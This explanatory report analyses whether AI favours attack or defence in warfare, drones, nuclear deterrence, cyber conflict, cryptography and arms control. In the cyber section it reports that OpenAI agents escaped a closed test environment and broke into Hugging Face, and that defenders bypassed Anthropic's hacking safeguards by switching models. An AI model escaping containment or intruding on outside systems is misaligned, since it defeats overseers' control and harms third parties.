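Precision weapons make it more important to find the enemy first. During the Second World War, German anti-aircraft gunners spent an average of $106,976 to bring down a heavy bomber, about what a B-17 cost, because nearly all their shells missed. In *Beast in the Machine*, US Air Force colonel Dougherty (2026) expects nearly every weapon to become accurate, so that an enemy can destroy whatever it can see. Dougherty warns that this may give attack a "crushing advantage" over defence unless armed forces change their form. The opening salvo could decide a campaign, which would tempt each side to strike first.

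AI helps the side that is searching. Scharre reports that American forces in the Iran war used it to rank targets and plan strikes, even while commanders were redirecting aircraft already in flight.

But AI can also help the side that is hiding. Heitzenrater and colleagues describe "fog of war machines", AI systems that would manage deception across a whole force. Such a system could move troops when no satellite was overhead, send decoys and false radio traffic, and reveal some real units to add to the confusion. RAND finds that AI will not remove the uncertainty of war and might increase it.

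According to ScienceBlog, part of RAND's argument is that combining data from many sensors into one picture is "NP-hard". This means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and the hardest cases can need more computing power than anyone could realistically have. This support is weaker than it may seem, because a commander rarely needs a perfect solution and ordinary cases may be much easier than the hardest ones. RAND also argues that no AI system can analyse information its sensors never collected, which is a stronger reason.

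Davis agrees that a fully transparent battlefield is unlikely but thinks large equipment has become harder to hide. An inflatable tank could fool the Germans in the Second World War, but a convincing decoy now also needs the right heat, electronic emissions and marks on the ground. Several kinds of sensor can pick out a tank at once, while a soldier with a phone in a city is easy to miss. RAND's second finding is therefore more likely to hold for small, scattered units than for armoured columns. Deception run by AI across a whole force has not yet been shown to work in a major war.

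Better target detection probably helps to defend territory, because attackers have to move while defenders can dig in, but it may also encourage a first strike. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, concludes that transparency favours defence while raising the risk of preemption. In Jervis's terms, the defender may be better off over a long war even though striking first looks attractive in a crisis.

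### Centralised against decentralised command

AI could in principle centralise or decentralise military decisions. A headquarters with enough computing power might direct every unit, or swarms might make their own decisions with little direction from above. Most Western forces use something in between, called mission command. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), leaders using this approach state their intent, the outcome they want and how much risk to accept. Subordinates then decide how to carry it out.

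RAND expects mission command to survive because the main limit on command is information, not thinking power. A unit at the front may know that a bridge has collapsed, while headquarters knows that reinforcements are on their way. AI can help both reason faster, but neither will have the other's information if the enemy is jamming their radios.

*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* illustrates a similar view with a scene in which a Ukrainian officer receives only the intelligence needed at that moment and requests a strike while analysts at headquarters are still assessing the whole situation.

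Scharre expects a larger change. A commander might direct thousands of drones that coordinate among themselves, which would require more decentralised structures than armies have now. The two forecasts are partly compatible, since a general can set a goal for a swarm much as for a battalion, but they differ on how much of the existing hierarchy would remain. RAND's forecast has the advantage that it could come true without any new kind of machine. It also has the least to do with attack and defence, although autonomy may help attackers somewhat more than defenders, because attackers tend to move away from their own cables and repair crews.

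### Ukraine and the war with Iran

In Ukraine, drones have made it dangerous to gather a large force anywhere near the front. Scharre reports that Ukraine produces four million drones a year and that drones have replaced artillery as the cause of most Russian casualties. An army has to concentrate its forces to take a position, but concentrated forces attract surveillance and then fire. Davis describes an infantry company that captures its objective and is then destroyed there.

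Armies can use so many drones because they are cheap. Davis calculates that the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile would buy more than 130 "first-person view" drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Even if only one in ten succeeded, that would mean 13 successful strikes. Such drones reportedly account for half of Russia's T-90 tank losses.

Davis rejects the debate over attack and defence because attackers and defenders both need to concentrate their forces and both suffer when they do. Still, the attacker has to cross open ground to gain anything, while the defender keeps what it holds in a stalemate. The political scientist Stephen Biddle, whom Davis cites as a sceptic, sees no reason why the fighting in Ukraine should transform American strategy.

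Ukraine is also better evidence about cheap drones than about AI. Most drones there still rely on a remote pilot or on simple automation, such as following a set route. AI matters most when jamming cuts the link to the pilot, and many Ukrainian drones can guide themselves over the last several hundred metres to the target. Drones can also get round jamming in other ways, such as by using a long fibre-optic cable. Davis notes that each side often adapts to the other's innovations in less than 12 weeks.

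The war with Iran, which lasted 39 days from 28 February to 8 April 2026, tested long-range strikes instead of ground attack. CNAS's *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), an extract from Scharre's essay, reports more than 13,000 American strikes on Iran, and over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones launched by Iran at countries in the region. Zakaria's *Iran and the new arithmetic of war* says drones made up about 71 per cent of the recorded strikes on Gulf states in the first week. Iranian missiles destroyed an American E-3 early-warning aircraft worth $300 million, leaving 15 in the fleet.

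Scharre says that the United States, Israel and the Gulf states shot down 1,700 missiles and drones. Dividing that by the number launched gives an interception rate of only about a quarter. But Scharre also describes missile defences as effective, so the two counts probably cover different periods or weapons and can't be used to calculate a reliable rate.

The cost figures are more useful. The table uses Scharre's prices for three American interceptors and two estimates of the price of an Iranian Shahed drone, on the assumption that one interceptor always destroys one drone.

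| Interceptor | Price | Cost to stop $1 of drone, if a Shahed costs $35,000 | Cost to stop $1 of drone, if a Shahed costs $7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | $4 million | $114 | $571 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | $3.57 | $17.86 |
| Merops | $15,000 | $0.43 | $2.14 |

By Jervis's money test, the attacker has a huge advantage over a defender who relies on Patriots. With Merops, the defender has the advantage if the higher estimate of the Shahed's cost is right, but the attacker keeps it if the lower one is right. The balance can therefore change with the price of one cheap component, even if neither side invents anything.

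These ratios leave out the value of what the drone would have hit. Spending $4 million on a Patriot interceptor to save a $300 million aircraft is sensible if there is another Patriot for the next drone, but even an effective defence fails when it runs out of interceptors. By 2 March the United Arab Emirates alone had reported 871 incoming missiles and drones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*. Lockheed made only about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025. Scharre estimates that the United States used roughly half of its Patriots during the war and between 50 and 80 per cent of its THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles.

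### Do drones and AI help weaker powers?

Scharre argues that drones and AI are narrowing the gap between the United States and its weaker adversaries. Cheap drones need no special technology, so the United States cannot stop others from making them. AI also spreads quickly because companies develop it for civilian customers. Scharre puts Chinese models only a few months behind American ones, and he expects every armed force, and even non-state groups, to get tools like those the United States used against Iran. The advantage would then depend on who learns to use them first. He cites Biddle's study of land wars from 1956 to 1992, which found that the average gap between the opponents' military technology was less than three years.

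American production supports the point about adoption. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*, the entire US military fielded sixteen thousand drones in 2026. Hegseth's target for 2027 is three hundred thousand. Replicator, a Pentagon programme begun in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly but produced only hundreds.

*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) argues instead that AI strongly favours major powers. It claims that Iran did well in that war because the American military had become obsolete, much as Russia's failure in Ukraine reflects problems in its own institutions. Part of Scharre's essay supports this objection, since it calls for tighter controls on chips on the grounds that using AI on a large scale takes a great deal of compute, and weaker states have less of it.

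Iran's arsenal also took long preparation. Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces it to the war with Iraq, when Iran introduced its first drone prototype in 1985 to watch Iraqi troops. It reports that Iran chose to avoid depending on foreign suppliers and expensive weapons. Other weak states could now move faster by buying commercial parts, but they would still need factories and trained crews.

The war shows that a weaker state can make an attack on it expensive and keep fighting. Cheap drones let Iran retaliate but gave it little protection, and it could not stop American aircraft from hitting its territory thousands of times. Scharre's argument is strongest as a claim about punishing a stronger enemy. There is much less evidence that these weapons would help a weak state conquer another country.

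### Could AI threaten nuclear retaliation?

Nuclear weapons deter attack because the victim can strike back, and Kallenborn notes that some theorists therefore regard them as the ultimate defensive weapon. States protect their ability to retaliate by putting missiles on submarines and on launchers that move by road or rail. If an enemy could find all of these missiles, it might destroy them in one strike and escape retaliation, so a technology that exposes them would favour attack.

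AI might do this by combining many weak signals. At sea, networks of sensors and uncrewed vessels could search for submarines, and software could pick out faint patterns that people would miss. On land, software could follow mobile launchers from one satellite image to the next. AI might also improve missile defences, which would then have to stop only the few missiles that survived a first strike. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists such defences among the advantages that some people expect to be decisive.

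Light and most radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so submarine hunters rely mainly on sound. Sound bends as temperature and pressure change, and a quiet submarine may make less noise than the waves and ships around it. AI can separate a faint signal from noise, but only if the signal reaches a sensor. Detections also go out of date, because a submarine moving at five knots could be anywhere in an area of about 2,400 square kilometres three hours later. Kallenborn adds that it would be difficult to run such a huge network and then strike what it finds.

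Launchers on land are easier to see, but they can hide in tunnels, use decoys and move while a missile is on its way. Iran fires many of its ballistic missiles from mobile launchers, and American control of the air did not stop the attacks during the Iran war, which suggests that such launchers are hard to eliminate. However, a small nuclear force would have fewer launchers to find, and an attacker would concentrate on it.

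The attacker would also need almost perfect results. If it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would destroy all ten only about 60 per cent of the time. A single survivor could carry dozens of warheads. But the chances might not be independent, because a new method of detection could work against every submarine of the same design. That possibility and the fifty-year lead in sensing that Pruet and colleagues imagined are the best reasons to keep taking the threat seriously.

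A state might respond to this danger long before it was real. It could build more warheads, or prepare to launch as soon as its sensors reported an attack, which would make a false alarm more dangerous.

### Why beliefs about the balance matter

The evidence on the balance between attack and defence comes from particular weapons in particular places. Drones have inflicted heavy losses on forces advancing on the ground in Ukraine, and long-range drones have cost less than most of the interceptors used against them in the Gulf. Neither war involved large swarms that chose their own targets. Because forces can adapt within 12 weeks, a measurement from one season may also be wrong by the next, while governments plan weapons years ahead.

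A mistaken belief that attack has the advantage can then lead a government to arm, as in Europe before 1914, even if the government is far from certain. Suppose it thinks there is only a one in ten chance that AI gives the attacker a decisive advantage. If being unprepared would mean a loss of 100 and a large strike force costs 5, it will buy the force, because the expected loss from going without is 10. A rival sees the purchases but not the doubts behind them. It may conclude that the government expects attack to succeed, raise its own estimate of the odds that AI favours attack, and arm in turn. Both could end up behaving as if they were in the worst of Jervis's four cases, even if defence had the advantage.

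Such mistakes mostly go uncorrected in peacetime. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that new weapons have repeatedly encouraged false ideas about how to win, and that Western armed forces are now making the same error about replacing people with machines. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* warns that winning the AI race does not guarantee a military benefit unless a state knows how it would use better AI to win. A state with strong defences could try to deter attack by showing how well they work, but rivals might learn from the demonstration how to get past them.

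## Does AI favour attack or defence in computer networks?

Attack and defence in computer networks often begin with the discovery of a software flaw, a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do things its owner did not intend. A defender who finds a flaw can patch it by changing the program to remove the mistake, while an attacker can use it to break in. AI can help both sides find flaws faster, and which side gains more depends on who searches first and how quickly fixes reach working computers. In 2026 AI was finding flaws faster than people could fix them, which favours attackers against anyone who is slow to update. Defenders could gain the advantage later if they fix most flaws before attackers can use them.

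The flaws most useful to an attacker are "zero days", which the software's developers and users do not know about. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, used four of them in Windows. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked whether attackers would end up with more or fewer zero days if both sides put more effort into looking for them.

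### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that attackers gain at first and defenders later. They compare the defender to a state building a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little good, because the attacker can go round it, as Germany went round France's Maginot Line in 1940. A wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful.

Their model assumes that each side finds flaws independently of the other, that no new flaws appear during the search, and that the number of flaws found grows in proportion to effort until none are left. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*. The defender has missed a fraction (*N* − *D*)/*N* of the flaws, so the attacker can expect to hold *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* zero days. If each side finds any given flaw with the same probability *p*, this becomes *N* × *p*(1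 − *p*).

In a program with 100 flaws, if *p* is 0.1, the attacker finds ten and the defender finds one of those ten, which leaves the attacker with nine. If *p* is 0.5, the attacker finds 50 and the defender finds 25 of them, leaving 25. If *p* is 0.9, the attacker finds 90 but the defender finds 81 of them, so the attacker is again left with nine. The attacker is left with the most flaws when each side finds half of them, and with none when both sides find them all.

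Giving both sides a better search tool can therefore make a program more or less safe, depending on what share of its flaws they were already finding. Nobody knows that share for real software, because nobody can count the flaws that remain. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* lists how common flaws are, and whether AI will find the subtle ones, among the unknowns that will decide whether AI favours attack or defence.

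Eric Rescorla, whom Garfinkel and Dafoe cite, argued that attackers rarely find the same flaws as defenders, so defenders' searches hardly reduce the number of flaws attackers can use. This holds in the model when both sides find few flaws. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports an older estimate that the flaws found by the two sides overlapped by 9 per cent in young software and 0.8 per cent in mature products. AI could raise the overlap if both sides use similar systems that detect similar mistakes, and Garfinkel and Dafoe find that this would help the defender. If both sides found the same 50 flaws, the attacker would be left with none instead of 25.

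### Slow fixes, unequal access and new code

In the model, a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. In practice, a developer has to write and test a patch, and then everyone who uses the program has to install it. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) called installation the hard part. Some systems cannot easily shut down or restart, and patches occasionally crash the computers they are meant to protect. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines.

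Attackers can also study a published patch to learn what flaw it fixed. According to *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, AI will favour defenders in the long run, but the release of a patch makes anyone who does not install it at once more vulnerable. To show how much this matters, the table extends the 100-flaw example and gives the number of flaws that attackers can use.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | All fixes installed at once | Half the fixes installed | No fixes installed, and attackers learn from every patch |
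|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 | 99 |

The later advantage for defenders disappears in both slower cases. If users install a share *s* of the defender's fixes in time, attackers hold 100 × *p*(1 − *sp*) flaws, a number that rises until *p* reaches 1/(2*s*). When *s* is a half or less, *p* never passes that point, so better searching on both sides always helps the attacker. The last column counts every flaw that either side has found, because an organisation that never updates is exposed to the defender's discoveries as well as the attacker's.

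Installing updates slowly used to be less dangerous because attackers were slow too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites research from 2017 that found people took about three weeks on average to turn a known flaw into a working attack. AI can shorten that time, as Lohn warned, while hospitals and water companies may take as long as ever to update their systems.

Unequal access to AI also changes how many flaws attackers can use. If attackers find half of the 100 flaws and the defender finds only a tenth, attackers have 45 that the defender has missed. If the defender has better tools and finds 90 while attackers find 50, attackers have five. A developer that gives defenders a new model first is trying to give them this advantage, which lasts only until attackers get something similar. Lohn estimated that Chinese models were about half a year behind the leading American ones.

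Developers introduce new flaws while defenders search for existing ones. If defenders remove 90 flaws a year from software that gains 100, it ends each year with 10 more flaws. AI writes code much faster than people do, so the total could grow even if each line is safer than before. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected defence to gain a decisive advantage only if defenders found a large majority of flaws and did so faster than developers introduced new ones.

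### Other advantages on each side

Finding flaws is only part of an attack. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do, then asked how AI might change each. He concluded that there is no single answer. Some of the arguments matter much more than others.

The best argument that AI favours defence is that defenders control how their networks are built. They decide what connects to the internet, who may open which files and what software to use. Large companies already do this well because they can pay experts. If expert AI became cheap, a school or small hospital could set up its network as carefully as a bank does, and might even be harder to attack because it has fewer systems. Defenders can also replace fragile software with software they can prove is free of certain flaws,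 which would leave even a superhuman attacker with fewer ways in.

Defenders can also use several layers of protection. Suppose a network has five, and each stops half of the attempts that reach it. One attempt in 32 gets through, so an attacker who makes 32 independent attempts has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. AI makes it easier to launch many more attempts, but the defender would need only ten more such layers to roughly offset a thousandfold increase.

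Layered defence works less well against an attacker who gets better at passing each layer. If each layer stopped only 40 per cent of attempts, about one in 13 would get through all five. Another paper by Lohn, *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), finds that the chance of a breach is especially sensitive to the relative speed of detection and intrusion. Defenders can add delays, for example by requiring a person to approve large transfers, while attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms. The sums also hold only if each attempt is independent, and Lohn warned in his 2026 testimony that layered defence breaks down against an AI system that keeps probing and learns where the holes are.

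The strongest argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one success. Lohn imagines a defender that has dealt with a million possible ways in, and a weaker attacker that knows of only a thousand. The attacker still succeeds if the defender has missed one of those thousand. Even if the defender had found 99.9 per cent of all flaws, an attacker who found 1,000 at random would on average have one that still worked. However, a real campaign may need several flaws in a row, and a much better defender might find everything that a weaker attacker could.

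Attackers also choose their targets, so they can look for the worst defences, and they can tolerate failure better. A defender has to keep services running and may need permission to wipe a computer or buy new software, whereas a criminal group can install a new AI tool the day it appears. If approval takes three months, a model that finds flaws in an hour instead of a day does not help the defender much.

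### Maschmeyer's case for defence and Withers's for attack

Maschmeyer (2025), in *Deception and Detection*, argues that AI helps defenders more than attackers because their tasks differ. An intruder must deceive people and security systems, which takes creativity. A defender mostly has to spot unusual patterns quickly in large amounts of data, which AI does very well. The largest organisations also have the most data for training defensive models.

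In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer expects attackers to exploit organisations that are slow to adopt AI in the short term, but he expects defence to gain a lasting advantage as adoption spreads. He cites as evidence a break-in in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed environment during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents took 17,600 actions in four days, about three a minute, and Hugging Face's own AI agents spotted them almost at once.

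The case supports his claim about noisy attacks, but the agents did get in. Detection limits damage only if defenders can act before the intruder reaches its target. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the intrusion with Anthropic's models, safeguards against hacking blocked them, so they turned to Chinese models that anyone can download. Restrictions that treat attackers and defenders alike can weaken defence, which is one difficulty with any rule that permits only defensive use.

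In CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), Caleb Withers says AI has so far helped defenders on balance but may come to favour attackers, partly because of cost. The best models increasingly need a lot of compute each time they run. If a thorough search of one system for vulnerabilities cost $10,000, a defender with 1,000 systems would have to spend $10 million to search them all, while an attacker could pick one and spend $10,000. The argument is weaker for widely used software, because one search by the developer protects every customer, and stronger for the many systems that organisations build or configure themselves.

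Cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which Withers attributes to the months of planning and thousands of hours of labour that a sophisticated attack requires. He argues that AI able to run a whole operation without people could make such attacks useful in a fast-moving war, and would leave less time to calm a crisis. There are early signs of this. Lohn's testimony describes a Chinese attacker who combined about twenty AI models to attack real victims. The tools were ordinary, but the AI could try many approaches.

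Withers and Maschmeyer disagree most clearly about unreliable AI. Withers thinks it favours attackers, since some of them do not mind failed attempts or damage to bystanders. Maschmeyer thinks it hurts attackers, because a model may alert the victim, attack the wrong company or invent the data it was supposed to steal. Each is probably right about a different kind of attacker. A criminal who will take money from anyone can tolerate mistakes that could ruin a spy service's attempt to steal one ministry's files unnoticed.

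Maschmeyer's premise that AI lacks creativity now looks doubtful. In 2025 the AI company XBow topped a public ranking of people and firms that earn rewards for reporting flaws, and in 2026 AI found new weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. His point about deception has held up better, though AI could improve at that too. The tentative RAND finding by Heitzenrater and colleagues also suggests that AI will favour defence in the long run. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long attackers will have the advantage and how much damage they could do in that time.

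### What happened in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company did not release it to the public. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but could not tell how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice. The difference affects the balance between attack and defence because a defender can patch a flaw without exploiting it, so a gain in exploitation alone mostly shortens the time that slow organisations have to update.

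Glasswing soon showed how hard it is to keep up with the fixes. According to Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, Anthropic said at one point that developers had patched only 75 of the 530 flaws it had reported to them, and that a serious flaw typically took about two weeks to patch. The patched share, 14 per cent, is far below the half that defenders need in the extended model. The comparison is a little unfair, since the count was a snapshot and attackers could not learn from patches that did not exist yet. But the list of unfixed flaws was also a tempting target for theft.

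Volunteers and small teams maintain much of the world's software. In his April testimony, Lohn said that AI was already generating more reports of flaws than they could handle, and that some had stopped paying rewards for new ones. He suggested that companies reporting flaws should do more of the work of writing and testing the patches. People who find a flaw usually give the developer 90 days before making it public, but Lohn thought this period might now have to depend on how many flaws are reported at once. He said it was "not clear yet" whether attackers or defenders would benefit.

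The October emergency over PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, was a partial test of whether AI favours attack or defence. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported that researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found two critical flaws in PHP, and that its developers published fixes on 21 October. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) says word of the flaws had leaked early. Many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes, and some organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no large wave of attacks.

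PHP's defenders did better than many had feared, partly because large organisations were willing to make their sites temporarily less available. A power station or hospital may not have that choice. The search that uncovered the flaws was also defensive, and if attackers had found them first, there would have been no patch to install.

Another project pointed to a way of avoiding the race altogether. On 22 October Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude, in a project with a partner called Theorem, had written machine-checked security proofs for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Such a proof shows that a program cannot fail in a particular way, whatever an attacker tries. Claude had to fix flaws in some libraries before the proofs would work. People had written such proofs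 before, but slowly. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

Proofs change the 100-flaw model by reducing the number of flaws. Once a proof rules out one kind of flaw, it no longer matters which side is better at finding that kind. But a proof covers only what it states. One of the 2026 proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or a thief who has the password. Lohn noted that most major intrusions have come from basic lapses such as default passwords, which AI can help to fix without proofs.

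### Weaknesses in encryption

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the companies' joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies had told the US government and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

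Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Widely used forms depend on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of working out which two large prime numbers someone multiplied together. A faster way of solving such a problem would weaken every program that uses that form of encryption, even if the program's code had no mistakes. Engineers could not fix this by changing a few lines and would have to replace the algorithm everywhere.

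Replacement algorithms already exist. Cryptographers designed these "post-quantum" algorithms to withstand future quantum computers, and they use different mathematics that the new findings do not affect. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret American ones, told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the change. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

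Even a quick change would come too late for some messages. In a notice quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they can. A patch protects a computer only from the day someone installs it, so it can't protect messages that a foreign government has already copied.

The severity of the weaknesses remains uncertain. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) distinguishes them from research Anthropic had published days earlier, which found theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms but gave no reason to stop using either. He reports that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the unpublished findings weaken an algorithm or break it. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*,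 VandeHei (2026) writes that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute.

Outsiders have tried to work out the rest, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem might be a way to attack common elliptic curves, another basis for encryption, without a quantum computer. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian worried that the lack of facts would lead organisations to rush to replace their encryption, which costs more and can bring down important systems.

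VandeHei also reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this line of research, partly because officials feared that China could steal it. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) says Reuters found that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused it. The rules under discussion would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the NSA a first look at new findings. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* added that the rules might also limit what commercial users could do. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) says the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, saying that it was not slowing AI.

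Anthropic and OpenAI argued against slowing research. Cryptographers trust an algorithm because many people have tried and failed to break it, and companies outside the United States also have advanced AI. If Chinese researchers would find the same weaknesses anyway, a pause in the United States would only delay the warning that an algorithm is weak. The argument for a pause is stronger if a rival is more likely to steal knowledge of a weakness than to discover it independently.

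### Why an intelligence agency may want secrecy

An agency that finds a weakness in a form of encryption can read the messages of anyone who uses it, but only for as long as they keep using it. If the agency reveals the weakness, its targets will switch to something else. The agency faces the same choice between secrecy and disclosure when it finds an ordinary software flaw, though usually with less at stake. It can tell the developer and make everyone safer, or keep the flaw secret and use it.

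A government that keeps a weakness secret leaves its own country exposed, because its banks, companies and soldiers often use the same encryption as its targets. Suppose secret access is worth 10 to the government, and a rival that found the same weakness would do damage worth 50. Secrecy is the better choice if the chance of the rival finding it is below 20 per cent. If AI raises that chance to 40 per cent, the expected damage is 20 and disclosure is better. Two companies found the December weaknesses separately, which suggests that it is no longer very unlikely for someone else to find the same weakness.

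*Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* uses two game-theory models in which states either share software flaws with developers or keep them for attack. In both, at least one state has an incentive to prepare for attack rather than protect its own systems, so it is not stable for every state to choose defence. This is the security dilemma, made worse because a stockpile of secret flaws cannot be seen the way missiles or ships can.

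Secrecy can also be defensive. Rivals who learn that a weakness exists have reason to search for it, and details would show them where to begin. An agency might therefore stay silent until its most important networks have changed their encryption. In December the NSA announced that there was a problem but withheld what it was. VandeHei reported that it gave this warning sooner than even the companies had expected, which counts against the idea that it simply wanted to exploit the findings. A right to see new findings first would serve both defence and attack, since an agency could use a weakness while assessing it.

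The United States has a formal procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, though Soghoian argues that it does not weigh secrecy and safety evenly. He also asks whether the NSA, which claims to employ more mathematicians than any other American organisation, knew about these weaknesses before the companies did. Only people with access to classified information can answer that.

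## Can rules separate defensive from offensive AI, and do they bind armed forces?

It is hard to write a rule that permits defensive AI and forbids offensive AI, because the software is often the same in both. Rules are more likely to work when they limit things outsiders can measure, such as a weapon's range or the size of a data centre. Even a workable rule may not bind armed forces, since Europe's main AI laws exclude them and most of the international commitments that do cover them are voluntary.

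### Capability, system or use

A rule can restrict a capability (what software can do), a system (a complete weapon) or a use (what people do with it). Cheap interceptor drones, like those that defend against Shaheds, show how each would work. Suppose radar directs an interceptor towards an approaching drone. The interceptor's camera picks up the drone, a trained network recognises it, and guidance software steers the interceptor into it.

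A common steering method is proportional navigation, in which the interceptor turns with a sideways acceleration of *N* × *V* × *ω*. Here *V* is its closing speed on the target, *ω* is the rate at which the direction to the target changes, and *N* is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If *V* is 80 metres per second, *ω* is 0.05 radians per second and *N* is 4, the interceptor accelerates sideways at 16 metres per second squared. When the direction stops changing, the two are on a collision course. The formula works just as well if the target is a lorry, so engineers who retrained the network on pictures of lorries could use the same software to guide a strike.

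A rule on this capability would therefore ban or permit interceptors and strike drones together. Limiting a capability makes more sense when states are willing to give it up altogether.

Complete systems are easier to tell apart because inspectors can measure a drone's battery, explosive charge and launcher. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty took this approach, banning American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres but exempting types that a state had developed and tested only to intercept objects above the ground. Years later, Russia complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States replied that the launchers lacked the necessary software and fire-control equipment. In August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the Pentagon tested a ground-launched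 cruise missile from a launcher of the same family. The test helps explain why Russia was not reassured by a promise about software, although it did not prove that the Romanian launchers could fire cruise missiles.

The interceptor drone poses the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Limiting its range would stop it from hitting a distant city but not a trench five kilometres away, and its owner could install the new software the night before an attack.

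A rule about use could allow the drone to hit aircraft and forbid it to hit anything on the ground. The law of war already regulates many weapons by use, since it forbids deliberate attacks on civilians with any weapon. But other states would usually learn of a violation only after the strike, and the army responsible would hold the drone's records. Even a drone that hits only aircraft can support an invasion by protecting advancing troops, as Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles did in 1973. A limit on systems gives more warning than a rule about use, so a treaty would probably need both.

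### When civilian and military technology look alike

Arms control also has to separate military technology from civilian technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that the prospects for an agreement depend on how the overlap between the two affects the information states need to make it work. The overlap is not an obstacle in itself, they argue, because every modern agreement limits something with a civilian use, and states have managed to restrict rockets, aircraft and naval vessels.

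They compare technologies in two respects. The first is whether outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. If they can't, inspectors have to look more closely to detect a violation. The second is how far the technology has spread through the civilian economy and the armed forces. When it is everywhere, a close inspection also reveals commercial and military secrets unrelated to the treaty. States must then choose between an agreement too weak to catch cheating and one that exposes too much. The table gives the four combinations, with illustrative examples.

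| Can outsiders tell military from civilian uses? | Is the technology widespread? | Prospects for arms control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Best, since states can often check from a distance | Long-range missiles in silos |
| Yes | Yes | Fair, since inspectors need only look for the military version | Bombers and airliners |
| No | No | Fair, since inspectors must go inside but have few sites to visit | Uranium enrichment |
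| No | Yes | Worst, since inspectors must look closely at a great many sites | Much of biotechnology and software |

Some invented figures show why the last combination is so difficult. Suppose a state values an effective ban at 100, and each close inspection exposes secrets it values at 2. Inspecting ten enrichment plants would expose secrets worth 20, so the state would accept the ban. Inspecting 1,000 laboratories would expose secrets worth 2,000, so the state would refuse even if it did not intend to cheat.

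Most AI software belongs in that last row. The Pentagon and the PLA both want commercial models for routine work such as translation. An inspector who found one of these models on a military server would learn almost nothing about whether the owner had broken a rule. To find out, the inspector would need to see the prompts, the data and the connected weapons, the things an army most wants to hide.

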